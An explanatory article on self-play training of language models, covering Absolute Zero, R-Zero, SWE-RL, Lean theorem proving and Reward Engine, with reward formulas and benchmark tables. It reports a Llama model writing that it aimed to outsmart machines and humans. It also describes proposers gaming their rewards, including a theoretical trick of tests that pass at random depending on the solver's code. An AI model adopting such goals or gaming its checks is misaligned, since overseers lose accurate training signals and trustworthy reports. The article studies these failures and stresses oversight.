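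2. A Python interpreter runs the proposed program. It rejects programs that crash, use packages that could harm the computer, or give different outputs on two runs. For the rest, it computes the correct output.
3. The model attempts the problems, and the interpreter checks its answers.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

The first example in the collection was a program that returned its input unchanged. Everything after that came from the model.

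The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer earns 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − s otherwise. For example, a problem that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns the proposer 0.75.

Zhao and colleagues say they aim to maximise learning progress, but their formula, like the one in RATs, measures difficulty rather than improvement. A coin toss that the solver guessed correctly half the time would keep earning a reward of 0.5, so the second run of each program is an important safeguard.

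### Scores against human-written problems

The main experiments started from two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). One was general and the other had extra training on code. The table compares Absolute Zero with reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected. The last column is the average of the coding and maths scores.

| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Maths | Average |
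|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code version | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code version | 22,000 collected coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Code version | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| General version | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General version | 57,000 collected maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| General version | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Absolute Zero's average of 50.4 beat the previous best, 48.6, but the two models had different starting points. When both methods started from the same general version, training on the 57,000 maths problems worked better than Absolute Zero. On Llama 3.1, a model from another family, training on collected problems raised the average from 16.0 to 20.5, while Absolute Zero raised it to 19.2. Absolute Zero began with one trivial program, yet training on the problems it invented worked nearly as well as training on human ones,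 and sometimes better.

The improvement in maths is more surprising, because the model practised only on code. Its maths score was 15.2 points higher than the code version's, although the best model trained on maths problems scored 45.8.

Larger models gained more. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a code model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tests resembling the practice problems, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

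Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general model only as a solver but still asked it for new problems, its average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's instructions had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8.

Zhao and colleagues also recorded some worrying reasoning from the Llama model. In one passage it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several like it. A few sentences are weak evidence that a model has such an aim, and a language model can pick up lines like these from fiction. The passages do show that the model's reasoning went unchecked, since the interpreter would have rewarded a correct answer whatever the model wrote before it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such training still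 needs human oversight, even if nobody has to write the problems.

### When a vote replaces the interpreter

An interpreter can't check the answers to most questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a majority vote instead. It trained two copies of one model in turn, one to write maths questions and the other to answer them, and treated the solver's most common answer to each question as correct.

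The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. An even split earns 1, seven votes out of ten earn 0.6, and a unanimous vote earns 0. Like the RATs task score, this peaks at one half. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven attempts agreed.

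Huang and colleagues followed three sizes of Qwen3 through four rounds, each with 15 steps of solver training. The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

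The gains were large but came almost entirely in the first round. The biggest model gained 5.5 points in that round and only one more point over the next two rounds. It then lost 2.6 points but still finished well above its starting score. In the main comparison, Absolute Zero raised the same model to 46.4, and an untrained proposer raised it to 45.0. Training the proposer therefore mattered more here than in Absolute Zero.

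Developers who have some human-labelled problems may find R-Zero most useful as preparation for training on them. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through R-Zero first than when it trained on the labelled problems alone.

### Wrong answers and bad questions

Suppose the solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times, and something else twice. 12 wins the vote and is treated as correct, the proposer earns the full reward of 1, and training pushes the solver towards 12. If the correct answer is 15, this training makes the solver more likely to get the question wrong.

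Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The vote was right on 79% of the first set, 69% of the second and 63% of the third. The questions were getting harder, as intended, and a vote is least reliable on hard questions. *CoVerRL* describes another problem, the consensus trap. Training rewards agreement, so the solver's answers grow more alike until it confidently repeats the same mistakes and the vote can't reveal them. *CoVerRL* has the model alternate between answering questions and verifying answers, so that the verifier can filter out some of these errors as it improves.

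A badly posed question can also split the vote. The answer to "In how many ways can six people sit at a table?" is 720 if the seats are numbered, but 120 if the table is round and only the order matters. A solver that understands both cases might give each answer half the time. The proposer would then earn the full reward for a question from which the solver could learn only how to guess the missing detail.

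R-Zero's filter removes questions on which hardly any answers agree, which catches some of the nonsense. Without the filter, the average score on general reasoning tests dropped from 31.2 to 26.7. The seating question would still pass, because its answers split five to five and the filter is designed to keep questions with an even split.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. In another check, with Gemini as the judge, the smallest model had started to get worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% right. Gemini's figures for the vote are lower than GPT-4o's, so neither set is exact. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes that output less varied and strengthens the model's existing biases.

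Results were worse when one model both set and answered the questions. Its maths score peaked after the first round, and by the fourth only 34% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues think a model becomes overconfident about questions it sets itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it checks answers with an interpreter, which doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

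### Old problems in new words

R-Zero penalises similar questions, and removing that penalty lowered its maths score by 3.3 points. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two ways a proposer can get round this kind of penalty. It can repeat a question from an earlier round, since the comparison covers only the current batch. It can also write questions that are worded differently but test the same skill. A question about two taps filling a bath and one about two painters sharing a wall have few words in common, but both need the same calculation.

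*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that proposers stop producing useful variety early in training, at about the time solvers level off. Standard measures, which compare wording, don't detect this. The paper's method for keeping the problems varied improved an 8-billion-parameter solver by an average of 4.4 points, with the largest gains on competition problems.

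Another remedy relies partly on people. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human-labelled examples and mixes such examples into the solver's training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method scored 3.0 points higher than R-Zero.

Self-play does not always plateau after three rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to a model that handles images as well as text. The model's score on visual maths rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising after two more, though five rounds is a short run. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that such systems keep improving only if each round gives the solver more learnable information.

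### Breaking and repairing real software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that a proposer needs material from outside the model. It offers a thought experiment in which a person who has only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python but little about how people build large programs. The paper's own proposer works with real software projects.

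A single model with 32 billion parameters acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it explores a project, works out how to run the tests, and removes code or reverses an old change so that some tests fail. It also weakens the tests to hide the bug. As solver, it receives the broken project and the missing tests, and must make all the tests pass. A failed repair can become a new bug, which resembles programmers' mistakes more closely than a deleted block of code does.

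The proposer gets a reward of −1 for a proposal that fails the automatic checks. It gets −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never fixes, and 1 − 1.8s for any other, where s is the fraction of attempts that fix the bug. A bug fixed in a quarter of attempts therefore earns 0.55. The solver makes about eight attempts, too few to distinguish a very hard bug from an impossible one, so the proposer does best with bugs that the solver fixes roughly one time in five.

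Wei and colleagues tested the model on 1,231 software problems from two benchmarks, with one attempt at each. The problems came as written descriptions, which the model had not seen during self-play. Self-play raised its success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The self-play model stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests for all 150 training steps. This comparison is stronger evidence for invented problems than Absolute Zero's main result, because both versions started from the same model and used the same projects.

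The instructions to the proposer mattered a good deal. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and the solver learned less. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty worked only slightly better than rewarding it for any valid bug, perhaps because a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to learn from. A solver that practised only on bugs from earlier runs did worse than one that was given new bugs.

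Other systems tie their problems to outside material in different ways:

- SPICE, which Wei and colleagues cite as a forerunner, bases its questions on documents and did better than systems without them.
- *Evolve on Graph* (2026) uses a knowledge graph, a network of recorded facts. The proposer has to look up the facts behind a question before writing it.
- *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses a standard optimisation program to compute the answer to each invented problem.
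- *SWE-growth* (2026) teaches its proposer from software problems that developers have already solved. A separate model, which never changes, attempts the same repairs as the solver, and any bug it fixes must be fixable.

Even with outside material, a sufficiently clever proposer can still cheat by creating its own version of the noisy-television problem. Wei and colleagues point out that the proposer could write a test that passes at random one time in five. It would then earn nearly its best possible reward forever, while the solver learned nothing. Running the test twice would expose this trick, but the proposer could instead make the result depend on the exact text of the solver's code. The results would then look random across different solutions but stay the same whenever the test was rerun on the same code.

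A proposer could also get stuck on one kind of problem, such as multiplying ever longer numbers. Wei and colleagues present both cases as theoretical and recommend limiting how far training can move the proposer from its original instructions.

### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had and saw a proposer go wrong in practice. Their solver writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so it can't get credit for an incorrect proof. They gave the solver 3,323 theorems to prove. For each one it had not yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related theorem for it to practise on.

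When the proposer was rewarded only for difficulty, it eventually filled its theorems with long strings of alternatives, of the form "A or B or C". Theorems like this made up over 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, but this didn't help it prove the ones people had chosen.

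Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third role, the guide, which scores each invented theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. This prevented the collapse. They estimated from fitted curves that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is small, given that they treat anything below 1.1 points with caution.

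Showing the proposer the unproved theorems made a bigger difference. A proposer that invented theorems without seeing them did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning with no invented theorems. The full system's projected share was 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model proved with four attempts at each. The result shows how much a small model can gain from long practice, but it is weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics, because the small one had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes.

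The solver can also stall self-play. With one common training method, the solver's attempts at a problem became nearly identical, so it solved each problem either always or never. The proposer then received no reward for almost all of the problems it wrote, so it had no way to improve. Self-play added essentially nothing to that method's final result.

Two later systems change the proposer's role. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards it for how a problem changes the solver, which is closer to learning progress than a difficulty score is. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) uses a fixed language model to revise problems instead of training a proposer, and the current solver's results determine which revisions to keep.

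### In what sense there is no external reward

In Absolute Zero, nobody attaches a score to any particular problem, and the proposer's reward is internal because it depends only on the model's own success rate. The solver's reward is harder to classify. Python determines what a program outputs, but Zhao and colleagues decided to reward the solver for predicting that output correctly. The model is best described as setting its own tasks but not the rule for success. The same applies to Bob, whose success depended on a simulator's measurements of where the blocks were.

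R-Zero comes closer to learning without external reward, since a vote among the solver's own answers supplies the label, but it is also the system whose labels deteriorated. The vote is a substitute for the right answer, and training goes wrong when the two differ. An internal score for surprise can't be false in this way, because it describes the agent's own model.

People also contributed much more than a rule for success. Every one of these models started with what it had learned from human text, and Huang and colleagues also instructed R-Zero to write competition maths problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Removing the restriction to maths hardly changed the results for the smaller model they tested and slightly improved them for the larger one, so that restriction was not essential. The models still needed what they had learned from human text, because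 a model that knew no maths could neither write the questions nor produce a useful vote.

This training also has a different purpose from curiosity. The robot dog's designers gave it no test to pass and wanted to see what it would do on its play mat. Researchers who train language models on invented problems nearly always want higher scores on known benchmarks, and they choose the kind of problem accordingly. They can also use benchmarks to decide when to stop training. R-Zero's main results come from the third round, just before the 4-billion-parameter model got worse, and a developer with no human-marked problems would have had trouble noticing the drop. Bailey and colleagues go further and put the target in the proposer's instructions. Their results suggest that without the target, the invented theorems would have been useless for their purpose.

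### Work that no program can check

Writing an office report is a task with no single correct answer, and a vote on the report's quality would mostly measure taste. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) has an agent work out its own test of success for such tasks. In the paper's example, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A check that the file exists would pass this report, and a language model asked for an overall opinion might too.

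The system drafts requirements from the task and a few trial attempts, then turns each requirement into a check that has to produce evidence, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%". It tests the checks on correct work, faulty work and near misses. When a check gives the wrong verdict, the system repairs it, but accepts the repair only if every case it previously judged correctly is still judged correctly. Finally, it freezes the checks and uses them to revise the work and choose the best version. Freezing them stops the agent from appearing to improve because the standard has changed.

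Feng and colleagues compared these home-made checks with the official graders of two benchmarks. In 82.3% of pairs of attempts on one benchmark and 80.5% on the other, the checks did not reverse the grader's ranking. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all three of its runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the first benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the second. Some of the gain may come from extra model calls, because the system made many more than a single attempt needs and the ordinary agent did not get the same budget.

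In Reward Engine, people supply the goal and the agent supplies the test, a job that Absolute Zero leaves to Python. Reward Engine doesn't train the model's weights. Feng and colleagues suggest using the checks for reinforcement learning but have not tried it. Training would test the checks much harder, since a model that practises against a fixed test for thousands of steps has many chances to find its gaps. Language models also supply the reference verdicts for the test cases, and nobody has measured how accurate those verdicts are. If a verdict is wrong, the rule that protects earlier correct judgements will also protect the mistake.
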